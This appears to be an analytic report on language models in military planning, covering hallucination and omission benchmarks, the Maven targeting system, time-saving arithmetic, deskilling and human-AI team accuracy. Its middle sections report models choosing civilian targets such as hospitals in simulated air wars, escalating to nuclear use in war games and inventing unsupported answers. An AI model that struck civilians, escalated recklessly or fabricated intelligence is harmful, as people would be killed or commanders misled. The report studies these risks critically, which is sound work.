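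*Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, explains that the short questions test whether a model can recall precise facts from its training. Another task asks about things that do not exist and counts a failure whenever the model treats them as real. The model has no documents to consult in either task. The nearest military equivalent is an intelligence officer asking about a village using a chatbot with no access to reports, while an officer whose tool searches the battalion's own reports faces a different risk.

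Language models hallucinate considerably less when they can search the web, but how often they still do so depends on the questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2 percent with web search. In OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5 generation on three sets of factual prompts, no model exceeded 5.7 percent with browsing on. The highest rate with browsing off was 37.7 percent, although that comparison included two additional models. To learn how often its own tool hallucinates, a military staff would have to test it on the kinds of questions the staff asks.

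Newer models are not better at everything. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats a test by Spracklen and colleagues of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Across the five models it tested, invented names accounted for 3.63 to 5.02 percent of package mentions. The best result in the original test was 3.59 percent, from GPT-4 Turbo. The weak models have largely caught up, but the best of these five is about level with the best of 2024. The five include smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the most capable systems might do better.

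The most relevant tests for a military staff give a model documents and then ask about something the documents do not contain. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found that a model can stick closely to its documents when they contain the answer and still invent answers when they do not. With about 128,000 word pieces of text, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3 percent for sticking to the documents but invented answers to 30.4 percent of the questions about nonexistent entities. Most models invented more as the text grew longer. GLM-4.5, given about 32,000 word pieces, invented nothing. Giving a model all forty patrol reports may therefore be riskier than giving it the five relevant ones, provided that those five include the report about the mines.

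Models released in 2026 seem to handle this better. In *HALC-Bench*, an industry analyst's test updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models for a figure that was missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence for the figure in 98.1 percent of questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 81.4 percent. Even at the higher rate, a staff that asks a hundred such questions should expect about two invented answers.

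Citing sources makes those two errors easier to catch. If every statement in a summary links to a patrol report, the intelligence officer can open the report and check the statement against it, which takes less time than searching for the report. However, a citation shows only where a statement is supposed to come from, and it doesn't help the officer find omissions.

### What a fluent brief leaves out

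Omission is the more common fault when current models do a real staff task. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the documents for ten fictional crises and asked for a mission analysis, the planning step before courses of action are developed. Each crisis had ten to twelve documents, some of them unconfirmed or contradicting one another. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the analyses against them.

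Each requirement is worth 2, 5 or 9 points and each listed mistake deducts 5 or 9, depending on importance. The score is the points earned minus the deductions, divided by the total points available. A brief that meets six of ten critical requirements and contains one critical mistake would score (54 − 9) / 90, or 0.5.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with a weighted score of 0.57 and 62 percent of items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58.1 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several documents, and 33.4 percent when it had to infer a judgment that no document contained. The models were good at restating the constraints on an operation. They were worst at listing the information the commander would need for coming decisions, meeting only 31 percent of those requirements.

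Omissions made up 60.2 percent of the briefs' failures to meet requirements, and incorrect or unsupported content made up 1.6 percent. These shares are approximate because they come from an automatic keyword count that left 28 percent of failures unclassified. An officer might not notice an omission when the brief's text is accurate and correctly cited. For example, one packet named seven partner governments in a table. The brief cited that table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", and a planner would need the names to request overflight rights.

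Errors of the opposite kind were fewer but serious. Each brief contained three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed, about two of them critical. In the section on known facts, models made the listed mistake in 44 percent of the places where they could have. A typical mistake is treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the battalion example, a model would turn "one patrol thinks the east bank is clear" into "the east bank is clear", and every later step would build on it.

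The benchmark has no human baseline, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had planners grade briefs but not write them. A tired battalion staff might also miss 38 percent of the items, so the result cannot show that models do this work worse than people. Four qualified planners who graded the same items often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grading model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A 3,000-word limit also lowered scores, by 0.078 for GPT-6 Astra.

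Scale AI, which led the work, has a commercial interest in the subject. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among the companies building language-model planning tools for the Pentagon. That would give it more reason to overstate the models' abilities than to understate them, so the low scores are probably not marketing, though a vendor can also profit from showing that customers need help.

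### Choosing targets

Some planning decisions, such as what to strike, have no factually correct answer. Drinkall studied this choice in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each, one language model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to attacks on military, dual-use and civilian sites. The civilian sites included a hospital and a refugee camp.

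Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 percent of its simulations and averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its simulations, with an average of 1.5 strikes, and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 percent, with an average of 0.9. Six countries taking three actions each per turn could take 252 actions over 14 turns, so Llama's strikes made up about 1.4 percent of the possible actions. Even at that low rate, Llama was likely to violate the laws of war at least once in a campaign.

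The expected harm also rose as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each type of strike a civilian death toll based on three real attacks from the past ten years. The average toll of strikes on dual-use and civilian sites went from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. He uses these numbers to compare models, not to forecast deaths, since the real toll would depend on warnings, time of day and how many people were nearby.

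A staff tool need not offer a hospital as an option, and these models date from 2024 and 2025. The results for dual-use sites are closer to the battalion's problem. All three models struck sites such as bridges, ports and power stations about 15 to 17 times per simulation, with no significant difference between them. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians, and the commander still has to assess both when a tool lists the bridge as a target.

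### Escalation in simulated crises

The best-known warnings about escalation date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let language models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game and found that the models could be more aggressive. *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026) reviews this kind of research and concludes that models may default to aggressive or biased answers when a situation is ambiguous.

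In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four rungs.

| Highest actions reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
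|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war. Payne's simulation included random accidents that sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one, and these turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into full nuclear war. Deadlines seemed to matter more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a time limit and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

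*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Eight models were asked to recommend an action to a named country in 76 escalation scenarios, which came in several versions. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. Recommendations to threaten their use were more common. Threats and use combined ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7.

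Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's rates are per game, while those of Jensen and colleagues are per recommendation. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 16 independent turns would use one in about 28 percent of games. Payne's rates are at least twice that, so the setting must matter too. His models faced an opponent that was also escalating, in a game that one side had to win. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, which is closer to how a staff would use an adviser, although their fixed options left out steps such as consulting an ally. Neither study gave people the same task, so neither can show that current models are more aggressive than human officers.

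Advice also changed with details a user might overlook. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons was 10 percent when the country in question was the United States and 31 percent when it was North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

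A more basic problem is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers put every prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks once sees one confident recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

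## How much staff time is saved, and does it go into harder thinking?

Asking a model the same question several times, opening the reports it cites and looking for what it left out all take time. A fair measure of what the tool saves has to subtract that time. For one piece of staff work:

net saving = *M* − (*P* + *C* + *e* × *R*)

Here *M* is the time the job takes by hand, *P* is the time spent prompting, *C* is the time spent checking, *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error, and *R* is the time a repair takes.

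Suppose a battalion's intelligence officer takes 6 hours to read and summarize forty patrol reports. With a language model, he spends half an hour writing the prompt and 3 hours checking the draft against the reports, and one draft in five takes another 4 hours to correct. The job now takes an average of 0.5 + 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.3 hours, which saves him 1.7 hours on average.

If he skips the check, he appears to save 5.5 hours, but one summary in five still contains a serious error that someone else now has to deal with. If each such error leads to 40 hours of replanning for the battalion, the average loss is 8 hours per summary, which is more than the tool saved. The table adds a middle option, a one-hour check that catches half the errors.

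| What the officer does | Hours he appears to save | Hours saved after the cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Spends an hour and catches half the errors | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Checks nothing | 5.5 | −2.5 |

Skipping the check would be the better choice if a missed error wasted less than 19 hours. The table leaves out errors in the handwritten summary, but a tired officer makes mistakes too, so a real comparison needs the error rate of both methods.

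If the officer still checks everything, cutting the model's error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent raises the saving only from 1.7 to 2.3 hours. Halving the checking time, for instance with links to the source reports, raises it to 3.2 hours, although the officer still has to read the reports themselves to find omissions.

People are also poor judges of how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. METR has since reported signs that newer tools do speed programmers up, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to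 be wary of military claims of time saved when nobody timed the work.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted staffing figure concerns the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence feeds, a map of friendly and enemy forces, and the steps for approving a strike in one piece of software. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the program behind it began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone video. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later refined the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

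Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The paper describes how the Army developed the software and deliberately leaves out operational details. It does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, accuracy or something else, and it gives no source for the comparison, so nobody outside the corps can tell whether the twenty people did work of the same quality.

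The two groups may not be comparable either. The 2003 staff worked in a real war, while the corps was exercising against targets that did not move, hide or shoot back in earnest. The wording suggests that the 2,000 includes people who supported the cell, whereas the 20 are those inside it. At least 21 companies helped develop the new system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Networks and satellites also improved in the twenty years between the two cases. It is quite plausible that the saving is large, but there is no proof that it is a hundredfold.

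Tech Brew has since applied the figure to the Iran war, writing that target identification took 2,000 analysts in 2003 and that AI "apparently helps reduce that to about 20 people." Probasco published her paper in August 2024, a year and a half before that war.

The figure is also not evidence for language models. The system Probasco describes gathers sensor data, uses computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) to highlight possible targets, and passes each request electronically from analyst to commander to firing unit. She does not mention a chatbot.

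Much of the benefit may come from putting the data in one place, which doesn't require conversational AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Taken literally, that is 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour day. If the software halved the collection time and all the freed time went into analysis, those 18 minutes would become more than five hours. Cukor was giving a rough impression in an interview, but officials describe the same problem. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

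Computer vision is different because much of its work was never done by hand. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that scans them all has not saved 85 years of staff time, because no army would have assigned an analyst to the task. It has produced more leads, which staff then have to check.

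CSIS says Maven's language layer, which was added later, lets analysts question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The only figure for its effect comes from an anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgment, but cites no test that measured judgment.

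### What the target counts measure

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited the 13,000 targets at a conference as an example of "using AI at scale" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The baselines for these counts conflict. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day. According to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the operation doubled the scale of the opening strikes on Iraq in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of 2003. If forces without Maven managed nearly half as many targets in 2003, 100 a day was not the limit. The sources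 may be counting different things, such as targets prepared and targets hit, but they don't say so.

The first day is also a poor measure of a staff's daily output, because planners had been preparing for it. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), citing unnamed sources in the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the attack. The campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS count in Newsmax. The average over 38 days was 342 a day.

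Kane and Chaudhry cite Manson's book as saying that Maven can now support 5,000 targets in a single day. The campaign averaged about 7 percent of that. Target selection was evidently no longer limiting the campaign, and the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets is a more likely limit. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios sources who said that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. At that point, selecting targets faster saves time on a task that the staff has nearly finished.

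Accounts of what the language models contributed differ widely. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting and summarizing intelligence reports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports a Pentagon claim about a rival company's chatbot. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". He says AI helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. This seems to conflict with the Post's account, which describes hundreds of AI-generated targets.

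The claims about time saved are just as imprecise. One of the Post's sources said planning had gone from weeks to nearly real time, while CBS News quotes an estimate of days to hours. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains why such figures may not describe the same work. AI tools can fuse data, spot objects, draft courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards, with a different degree of automation for each task. Saving several days on one task may not speed up the whole process if another task still takes a week.

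There is even less evidence on quality. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the targets hit included over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defenses and 1,450 for industry. These counts don't show how far each strike weakened Iran or how many strikes were mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-supported operations cannot say whether its tools make things better or worse.

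### A million and a half users

GenAI.mil is closer to an ordinary office tool. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to give its personnel commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million users in April. In June, Michael said 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day.

A more cautious official notice from CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, says that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform, which would include anyone who tried it once. It says they wrote tens of millions of prompts in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 per person, or two or three a week, so most of these people probably used the platform only occasionally.

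Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time by hand and five with AI. He offered this as an illustration of what an employee might do, without naming a particular report, and did not say whether the five hours included checking. Even if they did not, the tool could still save a lot, because checking and corrections would have to take another 195 hours to cancel the gain. A long report assembled mostly from existing papers, with weeks to correct it, is probably one of the best uses of a language model, whereas a battalion order due at dawn leaves far less time for corrections.

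Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used the platform for a congressional report and had called the result its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, concludes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good. In its notice, CDAO claims that personnel have cut many tasks "from months to days" but names none of them.

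Maven's usage figures have the same limitation. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the word pieces that language models process, during the Iran campaign. Harper reports about 50,000 Maven users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Dividing the peak by 100,000 gives 200,000 tokens per person per day, close to Breaking Defense's figure for a heavy individual user such as a programmer. Much of the traffic may therefore have come from automated agents. When the magazine asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war.

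Token counts can rise because a tool works badly. An officer who has to ask six times for a usable summary uses more tokens than one who gets one on the first try.

### Planning tools in war games

War games show planning more closely, but none of the published accounts compares staff time with and without the tool. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (February 2026), an instructor and two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College describe a language-model agent that judged the outcome of each move in a war game. They first converted doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' forces into a structured form the agent could search. That preparation counts toward the time spent on prompting, though a staff could spread it over many games.

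For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail in the prompt. The agent's rulings then consistently favored the friendly side, and people had to step in frequently to keep the game realistic. For the second, the staff ran two agents side by side and gave one a shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks. That agent's rulings seemed much more realistic to them. This was a useful discovery, but the long prompt had taken extra staff time to write and then more staff time to correct the rulings it produced.

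In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending ones. The agent ruled that the friendly force would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic and questioned it. The agent replied that the ruling assumed fully effective air support and artillery, and the planners realized that they had been assuming only marginal support. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the friendly figure fell to between 55 and 70 percent.

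The reruns show only that the agent's answers moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, although the article treats them as proof that the agent's logic was sound. The reruns can't show that 75 percent was right, because nobody compared that figure with a validated combat model or a real battle. Still, the exchange improved the planners' thinking by exposing an assumption they had not noticed. Finding it took time for questions and three reruns, and they would have missed it if they had accepted the first ruling to save time.

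Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report a worse outcome at the US Army War College. In a July 2025 game about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan took moments to produce and looked valid, but it did not account for resource limits, and the players needed thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it because the machine had approved it. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

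In a second exercise that month, student strategists used the same system to draft a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left out Taiwan throughout, and the system's output never mentioned it, so a human facilitator brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their own evidence anecdotal, conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one omission by a 2024 model is far too little evidence for that. The facilitator had seen other students overlook Taiwan since it dropped out of the news, so the tool may not have caused the omission. Still, it did not correct the omission, although advocates often say such tools broaden a staff's thinking.

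### Where the freed time went

The time a tool saves can go into better thinking, more output, a smaller staff or rest. Advocates usually promise better thinking. The Small Wars Journal article says that AI frees the staff for "higher-level critical thinking", but does not describe how the staff used any time saved. Kahn (2025) qualifies this claim in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writing that "in a perfect world" AI lets people spend more time on strategic choices, such as ensuring compliance with the laws of war.

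The public record on Maven points mostly to more output. After the 18th Airborne Corps' results, Army leaders aimed to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco. If the same twenty people made them, with one person on each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. The stated aim was to make many more decisions, though a commander could have used the efficiency to give the same number more thought.

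Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the Pentagon uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, which shows that a count of targets is a poor measure of whether decisions were good. The continued attacks have many possible causes, including war aims that no planning staff chose, so they do not show that AI made anyone's decisions worse.

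Stanley's own remarks, as Harper reports them, support part of Feldstein's criticism. He said the department was already very good at tactical uses of data, but not at connecting supply chains and procurement to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days, and that it had underestimated how long wars would last. Those are the harder questions that staff were supposed to spend the saved time on. Some effort did go toward logistics during the war. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes specialists building software with the staff of US Transportation Command. However, counting apps, like counting targets, does not measure whether planning improved.

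*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real test, though with civilians. The researchers studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months and gave a random selection of them an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the experiment, workers who used the assistant spent about two hours less a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did. The time saved seems to have gone largely into rest, which a tired battalion staff might also value. The firms gave the tool to individuals without reorganizing their teams, so a commander who assigned the saved hours to war-gaming might see a different result.

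AI may also change the kind of thinking that staff still do. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. They described shifting effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from producing an answer to fitting the tool's answer to the task. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These findings are all self-reported, and the survey cannot show whether the confidence or the lack of effort came first.

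Verification can be demanding work, and it tends to fall on the most experienced people. Suppose a captain used to write the intelligence summary in six hours and a major reviewed it in one. If the captain now produces it in half an hour but the major needs three hours to check it, the staff saves three and a half hours overall. The major loses two hours, though, and the tool was probably meant to protect the major's time for harder thinking.

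### Offloading and lost practice

Cognitive offloading saves effort now but may weaken the skill a person stops using. The most direct evidence from skilled work comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

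A drop of six percentage points within months is large for people who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. The result also covers only examinations done without the software, and detection may well have improved when it was switched on. The closest military parallel is an analyst who has grown used to Maven's yellow boxes around possible targets and then has to read raw drone images because the network is down.

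For language models, the better evidence concerns people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated from the start.

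The experiment covered about an hour's work and a quiz immediately afterwards, so it cannot show what happens over a career. But its conditions resemble the situation of the young battalion planners Scott describes. A lieutenant who has a model write his first twenty courses of action may finish them quickly but still be unable to judge the next one.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) drew more attention, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session most of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Lower brain activity may simply mean that the tool made the task easier, as intended. The memory result matters more for a staff, because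 an operations officer has to answer the commander's questions about a plan and change it under fire. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which participants switched conditions, so the evidence for any lasting effect is weak.

None of these experiments involved staff officers. A comparable military study would have to test planners without the tools, both before and after several months of using them, and no such study appears in the public record.

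### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people worse prepared for the work that remains. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

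Both tasks need skills that the operator no longer practices. Physical skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a problem, because people recall more easily what they use often. ACT-R's activation equation expresses the same idea. Watching is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. When the operator takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than usual.

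Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to do the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems, who hardly ever intervene, might therefore need the most training. For the battalion, this would mean using some of the hours a tool saves to practice planning without it.

The reply is that people can learn different skills. Kahn points to aviation, where pilots went from constantly steering the aircraft to supervising the systems that steer it. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely.

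Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that officers should learn to command AI agents as subordinates by studying what each can do, stating their intent clearly and building trust from observed performance. His own experience comes from a hobby project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware. The Small Wars Journal article likewise calls prompt design a new staff skill.

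A new skill can replace an old one only if people can check the machine without the old one. A catapult launch obeys known physics, and engineers can test the computer over thousands of launches, so the pilot doesn't need to be able to outperform it. A course of action rarely has that kind of test record, so an officer judging one has to know what a good plan looks like.

Nichols's own evidence shows how hard it is to supervise without that knowledge. He notes that in METR's test results, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task all six times but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander could not have guessed that from the difficulty of the tasks. Test records help where they exist, but elsewhere the officer has only his own understanding of the work to rely on. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off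 Maven's recognition algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling. They could do that because they could still recognize targets themselves.

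## Does a person with an AI adviser decide better than either alone?

Whether human judgment adds anything to a tool's output depends on how often users switch off a failing algorithm and how often they reject sound advice. Researchers measure the joint result against two benchmarks, which are easy to confuse.

A person working with a machine shows what researchers call augmentation if the two together do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than either one alone. Suppose an intelligence officer labels vehicles in drone images and is right 75 percent of the time, the software alone is right 90 percent of the time, and the officer using the software is right 85 percent of the time. This is augmentation but not synergy, so the vendor can truthfully advertise a gain of ten points even though the software is five points more accurate without the officer.

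*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) accepts the first benchmark where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. That covers much of a staff's work, because the commander makes the decision no matter how well the software might do alone. But a commander who relies on officers to catch the software's mistakes also needs the second benchmark, to check whether their review removes more errors than it adds. Individual skill doesn't determine how well a team performs. The Synthetic Teammate, for instance, scored far better as a pilot with simple software partners than in a crew with people.

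### What overruling costs

Even a competent officer can lower the software's accuracy from 90 percent to 85. Out of 100 images, the software labels 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. The officer overrules 5 of the wrong labels and corrects 4 of them. He also overrules 9 of the correct labels, making them wrong. The team ends up with 90 + 4 − 9, or 85, correct labels.

In general:

team accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × *s* − *r* × *w*

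Here *r* is the share of the machine's answers that are right, *d* is the share of its errors that the person overrules, *s* is the share of those that the person then gets right, and *w* is the share of correct answers that the person overrules. The team beats the machine when the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that

*w* < (1 − *r*) × *d* × *s* / *r*

In the example, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or about 4.4 percent. If the officer spoils four of the 90 correct labels, his mistakes cancel out his corrections. The limit falls quickly as the machine improves, even if he stays just as good at spotting its errors.

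| Machine's accuracy | Errors repaired per 100 decisions | Share of correct answers he can overrule before the team falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 26.7% |
| 90% | 4 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.4% |

When the machine is 90 percent accurate, the team gains less if the officer catches more errors than if he overrules fewer correct labels. If he overruled 80 percent of the errors instead of half, the team would reach 87.4 percent, still less accurate than the machine alone. If he caught errors at his original rate but overruled only 2 percent of the correct labels, it would reach 92.2 percent. These calculations assume that each question has one right answer, which suits vehicle labels better than plans, because an officer who replaces one workable plan with another may lose only time.

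*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and a machine together decide better than either alone, without assuming anything about how each reaches its answers. It cites a result by Peng and colleagues that this is generally impossible if the rule for combining the two judgments considers only each side's overall accuracy. An officer checking software that labels vehicles in images therefore needs to know more than that it is right 90 percent of the time. The officer also needs some sign that a particular label is wrong, such as a shadow that doesn't fit the vehicle.

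Campagner and colleagues also analyzed seven clinical cases and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine can discourage people from correcting it. In the formula, *d* would then fall as *r* rises. A staff that buys a better tool could therefore lose some of the human correction it had expected to keep.

### The evidence up to 2023

The standard reference is a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. From these they calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. This measure lets researchers compare experiments that use different scales.

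On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher in the experiments than people without it, an improvement known as augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone, so the experiments did not find synergy, which requires the combination to outperform both.

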